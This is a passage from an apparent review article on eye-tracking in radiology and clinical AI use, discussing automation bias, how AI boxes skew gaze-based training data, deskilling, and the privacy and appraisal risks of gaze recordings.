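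One radiologist in Matsumoto and colleagues' study gave answers that agreed with the AI display's boxes in 95% of cases. On 12 images that contained a lesion but no boxes, this reader was right twice with the display on and eight times with it off. Yet on images with correct boxes, the same reader typically looked at more of the lungs with the display on (53%) than off (47%). A supervisor who checked only gaze coverage would have concluded that AI made this reader more careful. The other two radiologists did slightly better on those 12 images with the display on than off.

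The same gap between looking and deciding appears outside radiology. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors fixated on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations, against 704 for safe advice), but the number of fixations did not predict how much the advice changed a doctor's prescription. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest relationship. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* similarly reports that doctors stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but still let some unsafe advice through.

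Gaze data is better evidence that a check did not happen than that one did. If a radiologist accepts an AI report after looking at the image for half a second, the check was inadequate, whatever the radiologist was thinking. A long look doesn't show that the check was adequate.

To test whether oversight works, a hospital could insert known AI errors and count how many its readers catch. It could also record each reader's answer before revealing the AI's, then count how often wrong advice overturns a correct initial judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure.

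Such tests may show that some readers resist bad advice well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers' odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high when a wrong first reading came from AI as when it came from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

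### Gaze recorded alongside AI

Thai and colleagues hope that recordings from everyday clinical work will eventually replace annotation. But as AI spreads, these recordings will increasingly show how people look at images that a model has already marked. If one model mistakenly puts a box on a rib end and the radiologist looks at it for a second, the gaze map used to train the next model will be bright there, and the next model will learn the first model's error as part of the expert's judgment.

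Combining recordings from several readers, as in the mitosis study, would not remove this error, because a false box draws many readers to the same place. If 14 readers saw a false box and responded like the colonoscopy doctors, about nine would look towards it, and the software could treat that as expert agreement. Using the recordings to audit the model that drew the boxes would also be circular, because the boxes influence where readers look.

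AI and templates also affect what readers leave out. Khoobi and colleagues' readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs when they used either template. Neither template had an entry for pneumothorax, which commonly shows there. A model trained on those recordings could learn to neglect that area.

Over a longer period, using AI may change readers' own skills. Luo and colleagues cite one study in which endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after a period of using it than before, and another that found no lasting change. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), Kay Wu warns that trainees who always read with AI may never develop some skills. She suggests that they interpret each image before seeing the AI's answer. This would also let developers record the reader's unaided gaze first, and then separately record how the reader responded to the AI. At a minimum,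 recording software should log what the AI displayed, where and when, so that developers can exclude or reweight the affected fixations.

### Privacy and appraisal

A gaze recording made to train a model also shows how long a radiologist spent on each patient and which areas they skipped. Researchers have already inferred pathologists' experience from how they navigate slides, and *AutoSIGHT* (2025) describes an eye-tracking system built to grade human expertise. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of AI assistants that respond to users' gaze, concludes that such systems need explicit governance and meaningful user controls. Nagendran et al. add that eye-tracking glasses film patients and colleagues as well as the wearer's eyes.

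Recordings could also mislead people in a dispute over a missed diagnosis. If a patient later develops lung cancer, the recording may show that the radiologist looked straight at the nodule for two seconds and reported nothing. A court might see this as negligence, even though experienced radiologists often look straight at nodules they miss.

Using gaze recordings to appraise radiologists would probably make the recordings worse training data. If a hospital required radiologists to cover 80% of each lung, they could meet the target by sweeping their eyes across the image, and models trained on the recordings would learn that sweep.

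Hospitals could reduce these risks by barring managers from using the recordings for discipline, or by converting gaze to maps at the workstation and deleting the raw data. They could also remove readers' names. But deleting raw data and names would limit research, because maps lose the order of fixations, and researchers cannot use anonymous files like REFLACX's to test a model on readers it was not trained on.
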